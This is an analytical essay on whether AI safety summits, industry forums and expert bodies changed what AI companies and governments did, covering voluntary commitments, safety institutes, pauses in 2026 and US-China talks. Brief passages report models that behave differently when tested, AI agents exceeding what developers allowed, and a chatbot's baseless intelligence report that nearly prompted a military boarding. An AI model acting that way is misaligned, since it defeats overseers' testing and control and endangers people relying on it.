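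Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made its safeguards depend on its rivals. In April 2025 it added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure risk against each other, standards could fall across the industry without anyone deciding that they should. Anthropic has kept revising its policy, and the latest version listed in METR's *Published company policies* is 3.4.

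### The White House commitments

An older set of promises allows a broader comparison. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple accepted them in 2024. The companies negotiated these commitments with the government rather than at a roundtable.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses in its AI systems. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

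The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Apple had signed a year after the first group, so it had less time to publish anything.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and got the points automatically. The other eight still averaged 84%.

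The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, and either would be the lowest of the eight averages. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the detailed table but is listed in the summary among the companies with none.

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them. None got the point for helping the public to understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

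#### What public documents can't show

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate evidence, so a company that scored zero may still be doing the work without publishing it. This is especially likely for security, because a full description of the defences would help an attacker. But Wang and colleagues point out that for each security question, at least one company met it, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

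A point doesn't show that the promise caused a company to act, either. The study has no scores from before 2023, so the researchers can't tell a company that started testing its models because of the White House from one that had always tested them. They also gave companies credit for helpful steps even when other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

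Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a promise, companies publish what they did about each part of it and what they changed. This would take very little effort. Anthropic already has a web page that lists what it has done about each of its commitments. The researchers praise the page but don't endorse its claims.

### Signing the EU code

Companies had more to lose by ignoring the EU's code of practice, because the AI Act binds them whether or not they sign. The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were not on the list.

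Signing the code required more of Mistral than of most other large signatories, which already had frameworks. Mistral had published none under the Seoul commitments, which carried no penalty. Signatories of the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework for any model that counts as a systemic risk, so Mistral accepted under a law much of what it had failed to deliver voluntarily.

The Commission said that during the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they had not yet carried out everything in the code. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order changes, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to Meta.

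The stakes for companies have therefore changed, but any effect on their conduct is harder to see because they send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and may publish only summaries. An investigation can also easily take longer than the few months since August.

### Standing bodies

Unlike a two-day summit, a standing body can keep asking its members what they have done. The best-known multi-stakeholder example is the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. In October 2023, just before Bletchley, it published guidance on releasing AI models safely. It advised developers of the most advanced models to begin with a gradual release and restricted access before considering whether to let anyone download them.

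Meta, a founding member, released its largest Llama 3.1 model for download in July 2024 and called it the first open model at the frontier. The release may not have contradicted the guidance, since rivals had offered similarly capable models for some time and Meta could say that the risks were familiar. But it is hard to find a case where the guidance clearly stopped a member from doing something profitable.

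Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said that civil society had a shrinking role there, and that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Members had joined for research and discussion, and never agreed to follow the Partnership's advice. A defender of the Partnership could point this out, but would largely be accepting Access Now's criticism.

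#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has only companies as members, so it is not multi-stakeholder. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In the White House study, these six companies had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

This doesn't show that membership improved them, because the largest and most closely watched developers are also the ones that joined. All six had signed the White House commitments in the first round, so early signing could also explain the gap. The only other company in that round was Inflection AI, which was not a member and scored 37%, below the average for non-members. Its score is weak evidence, from a single company, that signing early was not enough by itself to produce a high score.

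The Forum's most practical work is probably sharing information. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats, and worrying new capabilities. Sharing information is the simplest way for a forum to change behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that, at the end of 2024, all 16 companies they assessed belonged to some body that could share information, but only seven got credit for belonging to one that shares information about risks, mostly because they were members of the Forum.

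The content of the exchange is confidential for good reasons, so outsiders can't tell how useful it is. The Forum could still publish how many warnings its members sent each year and how many led another member to change a safeguard.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading developers stopped parts of their work. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced another pause, and later shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters.

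The timing suggests that new incidents led to the pauses, rather than the discussion of a pause at Bletchley in 2023. Each pause came after AI agents had gone beyond what their developers allowed, and the companies themselves linked the pauses to safety and security problems. OpenAI and Anthropic had also been attending the same forums for three years without pausing, so attendance alone can't explain the sudden change.

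Pressure from staff may have contributed to the August pauses, but the public evidence for it comes mostly from September, after the pauses, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. The law is a more likely explanation. The EU's enforcement powers began in August, and California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues explain. A company that had just had an incident therefore had good reason to look careful. But those laws had been coming for a long time, and without the incidents developers would have had little reason to pause in August.

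Competition mostly discouraged companies from pausing, since they would lose time to their rivals. This may help explain why the August pauses lasted only weeks and covered only some kinds of work.

Forums could still have influenced developers indirectly through their safety frameworks. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that in August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability, as defined in its safety framework. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. Defining the level in advance probably made it easier to decide what to stop. But OpenAI first published the framework before the Seoul summit, so little of this can be credited to the summit.

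#### Promises of outside evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this. Neither company promised to slow down alone. This roughly fits the collective action problem, because admitting an evaluator hurts a company much less than falling behind would.

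Outside evaluation was not a new idea. Most experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey of remedies had supported independent audits two years earlier, and forums had repeatedly recommended them. The forums may have made outside evaluation the obvious choice when the companies needed something to offer. To test this, researchers would need to know what else Anthropic and OpenAI considered in September, and whether anyone cited a forum when choosing.

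### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Like the 2023 commitments, it is an agreement between companies and a government.

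The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, including measures to stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
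- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

These are sensible choices. The last three deal with governance, where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between the typical framework and the best available practice. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, had no such outside auditor in the years when its members did worse than other companies.

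The accord's weak point is how audits would be judged. It sets up no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. If they do this without outsiders, they will decide how hard their own audits are.

The accord is voluntary, although its text allows that its measures could later become law. Nearly a month after the signing, Crowell & Moring still described it as a set of measures the companies had agreed to take. As of late November, the accord and the evaluator pledges are therefore best counted as promises. Anyone checking whether the companies are keeping them can start by asking each one to name its auditor and board committee members, and to say what the auditor is free to publish.

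## Whether governments changed what they do

Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, chaired the Bletchley table on international action. His summary, published by the UK government, listed three priorities for the following 12 months: a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses, a coordinated approach to safety research and model evaluation, and partnerships that spread the benefits of AI and narrow global inequalities. It left the work to "a range of multilateral fora". By the test for recommendations, these priorities have a date but no named government, no budget and nobody responsible for checking progress.

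Governments have since done something about all three, though much of it took longer than a year.

| Priority | What governments created | Money and powers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding | The International AI Safety Report, and later a UN scientific panel | British support for the report's staff; neither body can bind anyone | Second full edition in February, without American backing |
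| Coordinated research and evaluation | AI safety institutes and a network linking them | National budgets; access to models mostly depends on companies' consent | The British and American institutes and the network all have new names |
| Shared benefits | Separate funds and partnerships | Voluntary contributions | No common target or measure |

### The International AI Safety Report

The summit's clearest product is the "State of the Science" report. At a roundtable on the second day, ministers called the planned report "an important first step" and asked countries to nominate people to its Expert Advisory Panel, according to the UK government. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead the report and provided the supporting staff.

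Bengio's team reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. Independent researchers write a draft, then outside specialists and the advisory panel comment on it. For the first full edition, 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to the panel. These nominees can object to a passage, but Bengio and the writers decide what to change.

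At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such a body, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This takes years of preparation but makes it hard for them to disown the result. Bengio's team can publish much faster, and no government can delete a finding it dislikes, but governments have committed themselves to very little by taking part.

An interim edition came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit and well within Cuéllar's 12 months. The first full edition followed in January 2025. Bengio's team added two short updates in October and November 2025 because the evidence was changing too quickly for an annual report. They published the second full edition in February 2026.

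More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. They found that leading models could solve very hard problems in mathematics and programming but still failed at some simple tasks. Some models had begun to behave differently when they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon. This information is useful to ministers, and most governments have nobody who could have collected it.

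The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. Bengio told TIME that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to support the final text. Their decision is a poor result for a "shared understanding", since most of the leading developers are American, though it doesn't affect the quality of the science.

#### Has anyone used it?

Citations of the report are much easier to find than government actions that resulted from it. The Singapore Consensus built on it, and so did the experts who advised California on AI legislation. A citation shows that a drafter had access to the report, but not that it changed their mind, because they could have cited it after deciding what to write.

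Ideas from the report may also reach policy through people who worked on it. Bengio chaired one of the four groups that drafted the EU's code of practice while leading the report's first full edition. The four risks that companies must always assess under the code (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation) all appear in the report. However, several developers had already covered most of them in their own safety frameworks, so we would expect this overlap even if the code's drafters had not drawn on the report.

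The strongest evidence would be a government document that records a decision before and after officials read the report. A finance ministry might have such a document but would rarely publish it.

### AI safety institutes

The Bletchley meeting itself can't have caused the creation of the British and American AI safety institutes, although people often credit it with the creation of such government institutes. The chairs' summaries show that both had already been announced when the roundtables met. Participants at Donelan's table on what developers should do discussed the "recently announced UK and US AI Safety Institutes", according to the UK government. Participants at Finlay's table on national policy noted the same announcements and wanted more thought about what the institutes would do.

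Rishi Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, six days before the roundtables. It grew out of a taskforce that had received £100 million that April. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, announced the US institute in London on the first day of the summit.

The summit may still have influenced the timing. Two governments announced similar institutes within a week of each other, just before the summit, where both wanted to look well prepared. Companies similarly rushed to release frameworks before the Paris summit. In both cases, the approaching deadline probably mattered more than the discussions at the summit.

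The case that the summits influenced governments is stronger for the institutes that came later. Japan set one up in February 2024, and Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed within the year. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, a year after Bletchley, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. Some of these countries might have created an institute without the summits, but they seem unlikely to have formed a network.

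#### What the institutes can do

The institutes' funding differs greatly. Britain started with £100 million, while the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in its first year. Canada budgeted 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The network has no power over its members or over companies.

The members have tested models together several times. In the first exercise, in 2024, they ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the results. This matters because two governments that get different scores for the same model can't easily agree on whether it is dangerous. They extended the work to AI agents and several languages in a later exercise.

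The best evidence of an effect on developers comes from OpenAI. In September 2025 it said American government testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Combined with a known attack method, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. British testers had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and it changed some of those safeguards in response.

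This is a changed practice, the third of the four levels of evidence, and the link between the test and the fix is unusually direct. The account is OpenAI's own, but the company had little reason to invent flaws in its product. How much credit the forums deserve is unclear, because both governments had announced their institutes before Bletchley's chairs published their summaries.

The British institute's weak point is still access, because it has no legal right to examine a model before release and a developer can refuse. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, but they come from the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed more than two years before the summit.

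Both governments later changed the purpose of their institutes. In February 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which concentrates on national security and on helping American companies. In December the network also dropped "Safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The testing has continued, so the change is smaller than the new names suggest, but governments have lost a place where they might have studied harms such as discrimination together.

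#### Research funding

Governments have announced money for safety research at almost every stage. At the Seoul summit, Britain offered £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks. At the network's first meeting, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. In July 2025 the British institute and its partners, including the Canadian institute, Amazon and Anthropic, launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

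None of this shows that a forum increased total funding. Ministers like to have something to announce at a summit, so they may save up grants they would have made anyway. There also seems to be no public case of a funder moving money between subjects because a roundtable or an expert survey ranked one higher. It is too early to expect such a case from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, because the text appeared in July and a grant round usually takes longer than four months. But the first version came out in May 2025, which gave funders enough time to cite it in a call for proposals and explain what they had changed.

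If a funder wanted to settle the question, it could publish its draft budget from before a meeting next to the final one.

### Shared benefits

There is less evidence of progress on this priority than on Cuéllar's others. On the day his roundtable met, Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for AI projects in developing countries, mainly in Africa. Like the institutes, this funding was announced too early for the roundtable to have caused it.

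At the Paris summit in February 2025, France and a group of companies and foundations launched Current AI, which funds public-interest projects such as open data sets. It began with $400 million in pledges and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. A year later, in New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion in voluntary contributions to a global fund that would help poorer countries acquire skills, data and computing power. The four American technology companies that spend the most on data centres planned to invest roughly 200 times that amount in 2026, so even a full fund would do little to close the gap in computing power, though it could pay for a lot of skills training.

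The summary called for partnerships that narrow inequalities "rather than widen them", but nobody chose a measure of inequality or recorded its level in 2023. Without that baseline, even a very successful programme's effect on inequality would be hard to detect.

### How the summits changed

| Summit | Host's title | Main text from governments | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
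| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU, but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Declaration on access to AI and its economic and social benefits | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China |

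At the Seoul summit, ministers promised to work on common thresholds for when the risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards, and they aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Some companies missed the same deadline, but most companies published a document.

Safety could have become less prominent because the summits had new hosts or because new governments took office. France had chosen the title "AI Action Summit" and an agenda covering jobs, culture and investment well before Donald Trump won the American election in November 2024, so the broader agenda was France's decision. President Macron wanted to attract investment and promote Mistral, a French AI company. India had equally good reasons to talk about access, since it has few frontier developers and a large population that could benefit from AI.

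The American election explains what happened in Paris. On his first day back in office, three weeks before the summit, Trump revoked President Biden's order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. That order was probably the most important American AI safety rule of the period, and no summit agreement could keep it in force. Vice-President JD Vance then told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry.

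Britain declined to sign for almost the opposite reason. Its government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. Some critics suspected that Britain mainly wanted to please Washington, which the government denied. A count of signatures would group together a government that thought the summit focused too much on risk and one that wanted more on certain risks.

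The United States signed the voluntary New Delhi declaration, but at the same summit the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. In November 2026 Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Governments are more willing to sign a text that calls for less action, so the longer list of signatories from New Delhi is not a sign of stronger agreement than the shorter one from Bletchley.

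### The UN panel and dialogue

A UN advisory body is a better example than Bletchley of a multi-stakeholder forum whose recommendations led to new institutions. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed its 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society in October 2023. Its final report, in September 2024, made seven main recommendations, including an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. UN member states agreed to create both that month in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly set out the terms for both in August 2025.

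The scientific panel has 40 members who serve as individuals. They write an annual summary of the evidence, which must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all UN members, and other groups can take part. Like the panel, it cannot make rules. The General Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

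The sequence of documents is good evidence that the advisory body had some influence, since states adopted two of its proposals almost as it had framed them. The body didn't invent these proposals, though. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC before the body existed. States also left out most of the proposals that were more expensive than these.

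In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel can write a report without American consent, but it will have a harder time learning what the leading companies know.

The UN panel's work also overlaps with Bengio's report. Two reports could be useful if they independently reach the same conclusions. The UN panel can claim to represent countries that were not invited to Bletchley, while Bengio's team has more experience and a narrower subject. If the two reports disagree, a government that prefers to wait can cite whichever one supports waiting.

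### Did experts shape California's law?

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is one of the few laws written specifically for frontier developers. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The law is a good case for process tracing because the main drafts and reports are dated.

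1. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers liable for failing to prevent catastrophes. He asked a group of academics to advise on what to do instead.
2. In January 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which at first dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing centre.
3. In June 2025 the academics published their final report, recommending more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
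4. In July 2025 Wiener added safety frameworks and incident reports to SB 53, and said he was acting on the report.

The opening section of the law names the group, and the legislature copied some of the report's principles almost word for word, so the report very likely influenced the text.

The report's effect on the substance of the law is less clear. SB 1047 had already included written safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, so Wiener had these ideas before the report. The group's main contribution was probably to show which parts of the old bill the governor could accept. Newsom had commissioned the report, which made it awkward for him to veto a bill based on it. The group also favoured a large role for outside assessment of developers' claims, but the legislature didn't require independent audits in the final law.

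The group was an expert committee that took outside comments, so it was only loosely a multi-stakeholder forum. But it was connected to Bletchley in two ways. One of its three leaders, Cuéllar, had chaired the roundtable on international action there, and the group drew on the International AI Safety Report. We can't tell what Cuéllar would have written if he had not attended. He was a former judge of California's Supreme Court and had worked on technology policy for years, so he would probably have had views on the subject anyway.

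The Seoul commitments may also have made legislation easier, whereas the usual worry is that voluntary promises delay it. By 2025 most of the large American developers had published a framework, so a law requiring one added little to their costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly on the ground that it would put into law what leading developers already did. But even without Seoul, the EU's code would have given many of the same companies a reason to write frameworks.

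New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025 and said it built on California's. California's law influenced New York's directly, and any effect the original experts had on New York's law was indirect.

### Did unofficial talks prepare the US–China dialogue?

Supporters of Track II diplomacy hope that governments will adopt its ideas, and American and Chinese experts have had many chances to propose ideas on AI. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue since 2019, and the scientists who later met in Venice first met in October 2023. The agreement that the two governments announced in September 2026 looks at first like the result supporters wanted.

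ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government called it AI, but the statements are otherwise nearly identical.

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round. In November 2024, the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The present process began at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where the two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The article, published in July,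 covers former officials who argued that such talks would give Washington valuable information about China's progress and weaknesses. These former officials may have helped to maintain interest in talks, but the leaders had already decided to hold them.

#### The evidence for Track II

The subjects of the US-China dialogue match earlier expert recommendations. The Venice statement called for governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, and two years later the United States and China agreed on a channel for incidents. In a speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Experts in both countries had recommended such exchanges for years.

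This is weak evidence, because officials could easily have had the same idea themselves. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and any diplomat asked to reduce the danger from a new technology would probably suggest another. Stronger evidence would be an official crediting a particular meeting, a draft that passed from the experts to the negotiators, or distinctive wording that appears in both groups' texts. No such evidence seems to be public.

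The choice of negotiators, however, suggests that scientists did not lay the groundwork for the talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade talks, discussed AI in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations. If scientists had laid the groundwork, we might expect science or foreign ministries to lead the talks. But Track II meetings are usually confidential, and neither government would gain much by admitting that its ideas came from outsiders, so their silence about such influence is not strong evidence against it either.

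#### A near miss at sea

*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, offers a different explanation. It summarises CNN reporting that, in the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship's movements. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

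Huxiu bases its argument on the dates. CNN published the story on 18 September, the negotiators met on 20 September, and the agreement became public within the week. But the leaders had already agreed in May to hold talks, so the publicity can't have started the process. The incident itself might have, if senior officials heard about it in time, but neither government has linked the incident to the talks. The break-in at Hugging Face in July may also have had an influence, and would at least have made a channel for incidents seem more urgent in September than in May.

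Track II talks may have supplied ideas and personal contacts, but this evidence gives no good reason to say they caused the dialogue. The leaders' wish for something to announce at their summits explains the timing at least as well.

#### Has the dialogue met?

It has met once, if we count the discussion during the trade talks on 20 September. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", and the Chinese government said "in November". The Taiwanese news site udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. In it, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither article is evidence that the session took place.

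Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA points out that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The evidence for it is therefore one participant's account, which is even weaker than a chair's summary.

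The incident channel is also unfinished. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Huxiu reports that they had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. The experts at the Athens Roundtable, who had no military secrets to protect, couldn't agree on a definition of an incident either.
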